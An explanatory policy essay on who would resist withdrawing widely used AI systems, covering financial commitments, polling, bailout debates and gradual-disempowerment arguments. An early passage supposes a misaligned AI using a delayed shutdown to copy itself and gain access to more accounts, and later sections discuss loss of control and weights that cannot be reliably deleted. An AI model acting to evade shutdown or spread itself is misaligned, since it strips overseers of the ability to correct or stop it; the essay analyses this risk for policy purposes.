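# Vested interests and too-big-to-fail politics: who would resist withdrawing AI systems in wide use

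## What it means to withdraw an AI system, and who would lose by it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large AI models and sell access to them. Other organisations use these models in their work. An insurer uses one to read claims, a software company builds a product on one, and a government department uses one to draft letters. A system is embedded when an organisation has built its work, products or budget around it, so that removing it would be costly. Withdrawing such a system means taking it out of use, and many people would lose by that. AI now has several constituencies, meaning groups that gain from a policy or technology and can act politically to defend it.

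Most withdrawals leave time to argue, but an emergency reversal doesn't, because a government or developer that judges continued use dangerous orders the system out of use within hours to weeks. Groups that usually win slow fights over regulation might lose a fast one, or they might only need to delay the order to win.

Stalling matters most if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. An ordinary faulty product tends to do harm at a steady rate, so a month's delay adds about a month's harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that resources, continued operation and freedom of action can be useful to a system whatever its final goal. A capable misaligned system might therefore use the extra weeks to make itself harder to remove, for instance by copying itself or gaining access to more accounts. Meanwhile its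 customers keep giving it work, and if essential institutions share one model, its failures can affect them all at the same time. The paper does not claim that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. But the people deciding whether to withdraw a system may not know which kind they have, and if it is misaligned, a delay could leave them unable to remove it.

### Four scales of withdrawal

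The smallest withdrawal removes one version of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI pulled an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of release because the update made the model flatter users. OpenAI restored the previous version, and most people's work continued.

A broader form of withdrawal is for a government or a customer to drop a vendor. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally keeps for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Anthropic has said the label could put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Changing the model version would not have resolved the Pentagon's objection, because it was to the company.

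A government can also ban a type of use and leave the vendors alone, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition. The largest withdrawal would cover a whole class of systems. There is no real example of this, but a hypothetical one is an order to every provider in a country to shut down all general-purpose models above some level of capability.

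The substitutes get worse as the scope of a withdrawal grows. If one version is withdrawn, its users return to the previous one. If a vendor's systems are withdrawn, its customers switch to a competitor. If one use is banned, an office does that task by hand and keeps its AI for everything else. If a whole class of systems is withdrawn, users are left with manual methods and weaker software, and vendors that would have gained from a competitor's withdrawal now share an interest in opposing the order.

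Withdrawing a system already in use is different from halting the training of new models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not ask for GPT-4 to be withdrawn. A training halt hurts developers, their investors and their chip suppliers, who have all counted on the next model, but a hospital that relies on the current model might not notice for months. Switching off the current model hurts the hospital immediately, but only a switch-off removes a danger already in circulation. Because the two measures differ in whom they hurt and how soon, resistance to a training pause is a poor guide to resistance to a switch-off.

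### A firm, a sector, a system

People sometimes describe AI companies as too big to fail, meaning that their collapse would do so much damage that everyone expects a government to rescue them. The phrase blurs the difference between political protection for a firm, for a sector, and for a system in operation. Protecting one does not commit anybody to protecting the others.

A government can rescue a firm whose product is being discontinued. The US government bailed out General Motors in 2009, and the company still closed its Pontiac brand. A government could in principle also lend to an AI developer whose main model has been shut off.

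Letting an AI company fail also does not ensure that its system stops. The satellite-phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999 after spending billions of dollars on its network. New owners bought the satellites for about $25 million, the US Defense Department signed up as a customer, and the phones kept working. A bankrupt AI developer's most valuable asset might well be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A buyer of the weights could quickly restart the service, even if it was dangerous.

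A sector can lose many of its firms and carry on. According to Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, founders launched 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and 4,800 of them were gone by mid-2003, but people went on using the internet. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, wants Congress to refuse to bail out AI firms, related technology companies or the financial firms tied to them, and to demand public benefits such as equity stakes if it gives relief anyway. But Ramzanali also proposes that the government turn stranded data centres into a public cloud, which would keep the machines running under a different owner.

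Myers West, in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, likewise urged Congress to stop a bailout of the industry that is "arguably already underway". Both are arguing about who should bear financial losses, and someone on either side could still favour switching off a dangerous model immediately. The two questions are much harder to separate for banks, because a bank's payments tend to stop when the bank fails, so bank rescues are a limited precedent.

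### Who stands to lose

The groups below differ in what they would lose and in what they would need to preserve to avoid that loss. The last column is a rough guide, because many organisations belong to more than one group.

| Group | What it would lose | What it most needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | The value of stakes in developers, cloud companies and chipmakers | The firm, and the sector's prospects |
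| Lenders | Interest and principal on loans for data centres and chips | The firm that pays the rent |
| Suppliers of chips, power, buildings and computing capacity | Orders and rents | The sector |
| Employers | Savings on labour, and the cost of rehiring or retraining | Any system good enough for the job |
| Downstream businesses, whose products or operations run on another company's model | Their own product or operations, until they can switch models | The particular system |
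| Users | A tool, with the habits and stored work that go with it | The particular system |
| National governments | Tax on profits and capital gains, growth, military and administrative uses | Some of each |
| Local governments | Property tax and construction jobs | The data centres, whoever owns them |

The financial groups include more of the population than the word "investor" suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Anyone with an index fund owns some of that. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, describes a growing split between the companies that use the computing and the investors who own the buildings and equipment. Property trusts, infrastructure funds and private equity put up the capital, while banks,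 private credit funds and securitisation vehicles lend. Ramzanali notes that much of the money in private credit comes from ordinary savers, through retirement accounts, life insurance and pensions. Anthropic is also set to have a wider range of shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.

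AI developers and their suppliers own stakes in each other, so their interests are hard to separate. According to Myers West, OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, $250 billion from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from the data-centre company CoreWeave. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal to deploy Nvidia's systems, and a chip contract with AMD lets OpenAI acquire a tenth of AMD. If a government shut down OpenAI's models for long enough to threaten these payments, most of the industry would complain, including companies that compete with OpenAI for customers.

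Employers and downstream businesses are more numerous, and their likely response is harder to judge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that by the end of September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 had each brought it at least $10 million. Those sums don't measure how much customers would suffer without what they buy, or whether they would fight to keep it. Even heavy users may defend it only half-heartedly. Uber used up its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, Myers West told the committee, and its chief operating officer then remarked that the costs were getting harder to justify because they were not turning into useful features.

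### The size of the stake in late 2026

A withdrawal would hit revenue first. Anthropic told investors in October that it was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). EconoTimes puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. Ramzanali puts revenue for all of 2025 at $4 billion for Anthropic and $13 billion for OpenAI. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate, which scales up about a month of sales to a full year, had reached $81 billion. At that rate, the company would lose about $1.6 billion in revenue for each week of a complete stop. That is a large sum, but a government could cover it for a few weeks if it wanted to.

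Far more money has already gone into infrastructure. Morales (2026) reported in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* that the big technology companies had passed that total by July 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh tracks the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, not all of which is for AI. In 2020 these companies spent about $97 billion. By 2025 the figure had more than quadrupled, passing $400 billion, and forecasts for 2026 put it at $800 billion or more, which would be the first time it exceeded the cash their operations bring in. Because money already spent is gone either way, a withdrawal would take away only the income that the owners expected to earn on it. How much they lost would depend heavily on the scale of the withdrawal. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical training campus, by Van Nieuwerburgh's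 estimate, and much of it could run another company's model. The owners could therefore re-let it if a single version or vendor were withdrawn, but they would struggle to do so after an order that covered the whole class of systems.

The sums that companies have promised but not yet spent are larger still. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, with $1.3 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Some of the leases run for 30 years, and some of the money, such as the content deals at Alphabet and Amazon, is not for data centres. A Morgan Stanley count, cited in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), includes Nvidia and Broadcom as well and also comes to roughly $3 trillion,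 on top of about $770 billion in debts and leases already on the companies' balance sheets. The two counts overlap heavily, so they should not be added together.

Reports differ somewhat on how firm the promises are. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) describes the lease commitments, which it put at $1.09 trillion in August, as spending already locked in. Axios observes that the parties could in theory renegotiate. In an emergency they probably would, but Axios also reports that suppliers and data-centre developers borrow against these commitments before any payment falls due. A commitment may therefore already back a loan, and the lender will object if the commitment is weakened.

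Anthropic's commitments show how a withdrawal order might affect an AI company. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and the infrastructure behind it. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is nearly a year's revenue at the October rate. Most of the total falls due much later, some as late as 2045. Some of the agreements require payment even for capacity Anthropic does not use. If it had to withdraw a model, it would lose the model's revenue and still owe many of these payments, unless its contracts excused it.

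The effect on the American economy is smaller than one would expect from such sums. Furman, an economist at Harvard, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy to estimate that the build-out had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at roughly $840 billion a year, about 2.5 percent of GDP, but most of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports do not add to domestic output. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found the same pattern in the 2025 figures, with a very large boost to demand and a smaller one to GDP growth.

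An earlier, more dramatic figure still circulates. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, and Ramzanali repeats it as "over 90%". Furman warned at the time that this did not mean the economy would have stood still without the boom, since lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up about half the difference. The later estimate is the better guide because it accounts for how the economy would have performed without the boom, but a minister under pressure may well hear the earlier figure.

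In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the share gains vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next, well short of a recession. Furman cautions that this result comes from one model. Ramzanali is much gloomier, citing an estimate that a bust on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Both describe the end of an investment boom. Withdrawing a whole class of AI systems might cause that, but suspending one model for three weeks probably would not. Furman's figures also leave out any productivity gain from using AI, which Furman thinks is beginning to appear but is "debatable and not large". That gain is the part of the economic stake that would disappear the day a system was switched off, and the part for which the estimates are weakest.

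## The view that dependence will make AI politically impossible to withdraw

The most pessimistic view of withdrawal is based on how the stakes grow rather than how large they are today. As organisations build more of their work around AI, more people have reason to defend it, and the policies they win spread it further. Eventually, on this view, a government could know that a widely used system was dangerous and still be unable to order its withdrawal. The argument comes mostly from researchers who fear a slow loss of human control over society. Few of them say withdrawal will become impossible, and most think governments can still act in time. They were writing about slow change, so their argument needs some adjusting to apply to an emergency that lasts three weeks.

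### How the loop turns

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of the loop, in which companies that gain by replacing people with AI use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in their favour, which makes them wealthier still. A hypothetical benefits office that hands its casework to an AI system shows the steps in between.

An office adopts an AI system because it is cheap and everyone else is doing the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that insist on close human oversight to lose out to competitors. Training an expert takes years, but a model can be copied for the price of the computing. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. Once the system is in place, the office is unlikely to go back. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026)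 argues that institutions find it easier to keep improving their existing AI arrangement than to rethink the process without it.

Adoption then gives some people a reason to defend the system. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI company employees, service firms and infrastructure providers whose livelihoods depend on the system's continued growth. In the case of the benefits office, the defenders would also include the manager who took credit for the savings and the finance ministry that has already spent them. If each of them separately objects to a shutdown, they form a coalition in effect, even without coordinating.

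The defenders then win policies that favour more adoption. Kulveit and colleagues offer the tobacco industry as a precedent, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. The benefits office's vendor might lobby for a law that lets AI approve claims without a caseworker's signature. If the law passes, the next office has even more reason to buy the system.

By then, stopping is harder than it was at the start. The caseworkers have left, and few people have trained for a job they expect a machine to take. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this loss of skill mathematically. In the model, human skill drops abruptly when AI capability reaches a threshold. The speed at which people regain a skill depends on how much of it they still have, so a society that has handed a skill over completely barely recovers it after losing the AI. This last result applies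 only to complete delegation. An office that automated its casework two years ago could probably still find people who remember how to do it.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) connects this kind of lock-in to the political scientist Paul Pierson's work on increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. The paper recommends assessing dependence before it becomes entrenched. This advice matters for emergencies because lock-in develops over years. Nobody can lobby a new law through in a fortnight, so the response to an emergency depends mostly on the conditions lock-in has already created, which might include an office with no manual procedure or a regulator that never got the power to order a shutdown.

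### Institutions that no longer need people

The loop is part of a larger argument about why institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues think that votes and consumer choices explain this only in part, and that institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them.

People earn money by working and then spend it, so companies make what people want. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. Culture has depended on people too, since an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community.

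AI could take over the human part in all of these. People might then lose influence over what happens while keeping their votes and perhaps even growing richer, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer secure basic needs. Either could happen without an AI plotting to seize power, if companies, governments and individuals keep choosing the cheaper or more capable option.

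Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another moves the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens who lived on those payments would have less influence over the government. They also worry that asking the state to police AI-made culture would give it more control over what citizens hear. They support limits on AI, but mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more value it sacrifices, and countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't.

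If this argument is right, the people most likely to demand a withdrawal would have lost the means to force one. A strike, for example, puts no pressure on an employer who no longer needs the workers. This is a serious obstacle when an AI system mainly endangers the public, but a smaller one when it also endangers the people running the government, because they can order a shutdown without being forced to.

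### What those in power would want

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on the motives of states, corporations and bureaucracies, which they call powerful actors. They argue that these actors look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can help remove those actors from power.

AI that could do any job would take away a government's financial reason to invest in its citizens. It would also weaken the political reason, because a government with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones has less to fear from a revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* compares this situation to that of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and so gain little by educating their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil runs out and AI keeps improving. They think countries could escape this effect through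 strong democratic institutions or an economy that keeps human work at its centre. Their example of success is Norway, which they contrast with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though one reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

The essay is about investment in people, so applying it to withdrawal is an extrapolation. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would presumably hesitate to shut those companies down. But it would depend on AI as a whole, and could switch off one dangerous model while continuing to tax the rest. It might act quickly, because a misaligned system that nobody can remove would threaten its own power. The incentives that Drago and Laine describe therefore suggest that governments would fiercely resist withdrawing a whole class of systems but would resist withdrawing one version much less.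 The exception would be a government that got most of its money or policing from the system it needed to stop.

### Losing the option of restraint

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they come to want to. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, lists fifteen ways they could lose that ability. Some are technical. For example, governments might lose track of AI chips, or better methods might let developers train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. Five are political, including society's dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies.

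Barnett rates societal dependence as difficult to reverse and company influence as reversible, and says each makes the other worse. The loop therefore appears here too, but company influence is its weak point. A government that curbed this influence, including the companies' political spending, could slow further dependence even though it could not quickly undo existing dependence. Barnett does not explain the basis for the ratings, so they are best read as one specialist's judgement.

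According to Barnett, dependence makes AI harder to withdraw partly because the losses from stopping would be immediate and obvious, so they could dominate the debate even if continuing was more dangerous. To reduce those losses, Barnett would ban the training of any model that requires more than a set amount of computing power, but let people keep using the models they already have. Most customers would then have little reason to join developers and investors in objecting.

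This concession depends on Barnett's stated assumption that the existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. An emergency reversal starts when that assumption has failed. The government then has to restrict a model's use, and every customer the concession had satisfied has a reason to object again. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" makes this more likely than it might sound, because it covers models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. An ordinary product that is good at AI research might qualify.

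Stopping use is also harder than stopping training. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could power down their chips and let rivals' inspectors check, but this would also end the economic benefits of the models still in use. If only the newest model was dangerous, some use might continue. Barnett discusses checks that would limit chips to running approved models, and customers could then fall back on an older one.

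### Four reasons not to switch it off

Even an operator with a working off switch may decide not to use it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, study this with a method from safety-critical industries. The method treats a system as a process and a controller that has to keep the process within safe limits. Accidents can happen because the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives it too late, or ends it too soon.

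In one of their scenarios, people know that an AI system should go offline but leave it running. The reasons may be economic, because the organisation earns money from the system or needs it to compete, or operational, because a shutdown would disrupt an essential service. They may also be political, because powerful backers want a return on their investment, or psychological, because people who have staked money and reputation on a project find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong.

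These reasons probably matter at different moments in an emergency. Psychological resistance can begin at once if the official who reads the first warning also approved the system. Operational dependence also causes problems immediately, and money does little to relieve it unless a substitute already exists. Economic losses are easier to deal with quickly, because a government can promise compensation. Political opposition needs time to organise and may be strongest after a few weeks. Barrett and colleagues describe a related scenario in which people relax a safeguard too early because no accident has happened. A withdrawal order could therefore last through its first week but be lifted before anyone has fixed the system.

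The paper does not show how often any of this happens. Its scenarios are the analysts' own, and its worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats for bomb threats. The paper also leaves out the regulators and senior managers above the operator, so it explains why a company might not switch off its own system better than why a government might not order the company to. Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that there can be strong pressure to keep a system running even when it is technically possible to stop it, but they think this pressure can be overcome. In their view, independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and a rehearsed transition all make interruption easier.

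### How much of this anyone has measured

Most of the argument is reasoning about incentives. For each step, the table lists the support from these works and a result that should make a reader doubt that step.

| Step | Support offered | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations adopt AI and lose the ability to work without it | Economic reasoning in Kulveit and colleagues; a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox* | Organisations lose a system and soon restore service by hand or with another model |
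| Those who depend on AI defend it | Scenarios in Jedlička and in Barrett and colleagues | Heavy users stay silent, or support the order, when a government withdraws a system they rely on |
| Their defence wins policies that spread AI | The tobacco precedent in Kulveit and colleagues; present-day lobbying in Barnett | Rules on AI become stricter as its use grows |
| Each round makes stopping costlier | Ratings in Barnett | Dropping a vendor gets easier from year to year although more organisations use AI |

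The most solid figures in *Gradual Disempowerment*, on consumer spending and labour's share of GDP, measure how much the economy relies on people now but not how fast that is changing. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the change, such as tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, but report no results. Drago and Laine name another indicator, a shift in government revenue towards the pattern of oil states.

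Others have asked for the view to be made more specific. A reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the idea still lacks a framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of AI models for cases in which relying on one distorts a person's view of reality or judgement of what matters. It links these cases to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, but a person's over-reliance on a chatbot does not establish that a constituency would fight to keep it.

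Critics also think the loop leaves out the people who would push back. Jedlička complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and cites the Luddites and strikes over AI in the creative industries as evidence that people resist. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that voters shut out of an AI boom "may well stop the boom from arriving at all". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why society couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. Jedlička's complaint is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues consider whether institutions might check one another and explain why they doubt it. But their doubts are strongest for a future in which AI has already replaced most workers and much of the police, and until then angry voters remain an obstacle to the loop.

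The view is also hard to test with more data alone, because its defenders can explain any successful withdrawal by saying that dependence was not yet deep enough. To be testable, the view has to predict a trend, and the fairest prediction is that a withdrawal of a given scale will meet more resistance as more organisations rely on AI. OpenAI's removal of the GPT-4o update is a poor test, because the previous version was available to replace it. A better test would be the sudden loss of a system that many organisations depended on and could not easily replace.

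## The view that the coalition behind AI is weaker than it looks

The feedback loop protects AI only if the people who depend on AI can win political fights. Some observers of Washington doubt that they could, because they think the AI industry has plenty of money but few voters and few political allies. Anton Leicht makes the fullest case for this view in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, a late 2025 essay on whether the US government would bail out OpenAI. He thinks it probably would not, for three reasons that apply only partly to a withdrawal because they concern a financial rescue.

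### Why Leicht doubts there would be a bailout

Leicht argues that governments rescue large firms because they matter politically, through jobs or strategic value, and that a high market value is not enough. The carmakers that the US government rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, a state that both parties need to win. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, which Leicht calls "electorally peripheral". The government bailed out Lockheed in 1971 because the military needed what it built. AI companies could claim the same importance, but Leicht expects the claim to sound weak after a crash, because sceptics would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue projections.

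That last point does not apply to an emergency reversal. A crash suggests that AI was worth less than its backers thought, but a model that is dangerous because it is so capable has not been overrated. The armed forces might want to keep such a model because of the same capabilities that make others want it withdrawn.

The second reason is that much of what the industry owns could be put to other uses. Much of the money is in commitments to buy unshipped chips and rent unbuilt data centres. Other companies could take over the finished data centres and the staff, though at a lower price, whereas a car plant is expensive to convert. Leicht therefore expects a crash to hurt institutional investors without destroying much that the country needs. This may understate the risk from the unbuilt part, since Axios reported that suppliers already borrow against those commitments. Leicht would also like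 research into other uses for the computing power. Owners would need those uses most after an order to withdraw the whole class of systems.

Leicht's third reason is that AI is unpopular, so a bailout would be too. Two prominent Republicans, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, have already come out against the industry, and Leicht thinks left-wing populists could easily do the same. Of his reasons, this one applies best to a withdrawal, because a politician might gain votes by switching off an AI company's model.

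### The value of seeming too big to fail

Leicht doubts that OpenAI's main aim was ever to get a bailout. A firm can gain from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue comes.

AI developers gain politically and financially from seeming too big to fail. They want government help with building permits, electricity and copyright, and officials have a reason to keep helping if they fear that a developer's collapse would bring down the stock market. Investors and foreign governments will also sign riskier deals with a company that they expect Washington to save. The expectation alone is enough to cause this moral hazard, meaning extra risk-taking by those who expect others to bear the losses. Each new deal also gives another company a reason to plead for OpenAI, so the impression that it is too big to fail becomes slightly more accurate as it spreads.

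Leicht thinks the strategy works best while nobody mentions it. It suffered when OpenAI's finance chief spoke openly of a federal "backstop" and the White House ruled one out.

Appearing strong might help the coalition more in an emergency than in a slow dispute. An official with two days to decide cannot check whether shutting down a model would cause a crash. If the company warns that it would, the official may wait for advice, giving the coalition the delay it wanted even if it has little real power.

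### "If one fails, others will take its place"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, gave a different reason for refusing a bailout. In a post reported by Asianet Newsable, he wrote that the United States had at least five major companies building the most advanced models, and that "if one fails, others will take its place". The government would instead help by easing permits and expanding power generation.

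The rivalry between vendors is also a good reason to think that a government could withdraw one vendor's systems. It is hard for a vendor to claim that the country cannot manage without it when four rivals are offering to take its customers. The Pentagon, for example, changed vendors after its dispute with Anthropic. The argument assumes that the rivals have enough spare computing capacity and that their models do not share the fault that prompted the withdrawal. Leicht also doubts that the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, because OpenAI has so many deals with other companies and so much influence on investors' mood. An order that suspended one model and left OpenAI solvent would avoid much of that problem.

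However, the argument doesn't extend to withdrawing every vendor's systems. Any one of the five companies is expendable because the other four can take its place, but an order that stopped all five would leave no replacement.

Sacks has never suggested that the country could do without all its AI companies. Later the same month, he warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", while still opposing bailouts, according to Asianet Newsable. In May 2026, two months after leaving the post, he wrote that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", as Bove (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. In support, he attributed 75 percent of first-quarter growth to AI. That figure is calculated in the same way as the 92 percent figure for early 2025 and probably overstates the effect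 for the same reasons. Still, his position shows how someone can be relaxed about losing any one AI company and firmly against stopping them all.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Leicht's third reason has held up well. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that used random samples and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's survey, people more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and more than five to one in 2026.

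The table shortens the questions from Pew's survey and three newer polls. The newer polls are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AP-NORC poll described by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll covered in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

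| Survey | Sample and date (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in between |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide, released 30 September | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
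| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in ABC News | 2,545 adults, 9–13 October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in ABC News | The same | Is AI good or bad for you personally? | 50% good, 49% bad |

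Opinion of AI was less negative in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), which found 46 percent favourable and 45 percent unfavourable in early October, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. The balance therefore depends partly on the question and may change from month to month, but AI is far from popular even in this poll.

Dislike of AI crosses party lines, though unevenly. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but in the ABC poll a narrow majority of Republicans called AI good for society. Neither party has claimed the issue, and 39 percent of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither to handle AI well. Voters angry about AI therefore have no obvious party to reward for acting against it.

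None of these questions is about giving up an AI system that people already use. The closest is Quinnipiac's, which offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Someone could want companies to develop new models more slowly and still be angry about losing the current one. The even split on whether AI is good for people personally is probably a better guide to how they would react to a withdrawal, and it is much less negative about AI than the other results.

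### Opposition to rescues on the left and the right

Politicians seem to have reached the conclusion Leicht expected, at least about money. By late 2025, Quartz reported, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, and the Trump White House both opposed bailing out AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren said OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government to make a rescue unavoidable. Senator Ron Wyden was more open to a bailout, but wanted vigorous oversight in place before agreeing to anything.

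The opposition has continued as worries about a crash have grown. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the industry's demands. Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* (2026) reports similar appeals from watchdog groups in November, as Nvidia's shares fell. On the right, Kyrylenko (2026) objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that public stakes in AI companies would concentrate more power in Washington.

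These critics agree on refusing money, but they might well disagree about ordering a system shut down. Someone who thinks a government shareholding gives Washington too much power may object to a government off switch for the same reason.

### Companies that hold themselves back

The coalition also looks weaker if some of its leading members want restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted a slowdown to be possible but did not ask for one to begin.

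Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also proposed that the government should be able to block the release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

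The six-week delay will probably do little to slow dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is this small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress, which Lifland thinks slightly understates the effect. By the same model, Anthropic's new plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones would achieve more. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

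A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, doubted that the delay was a sacrifice, asking whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Parekh (2026), *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. This is only mild evidence that investors will tolerate restraint, because it covers one morning's trading in a share that had just fallen below its offer price.

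Like any training pause, the delay left customers with the models they already had, so it is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a withdrawal. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The delay is better evidence of a split over how fast to go. That split could still matter in an emergency, because an industry whose leaders have publicly asked for government power to block dangerous models would find it awkward to argue against such power.

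### Disliked companies with well-liked customers

The main reply to this view is that an unpopular industry can still be protected if its customers are not unpopular. Sacks made a version of this argument in May: "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is."

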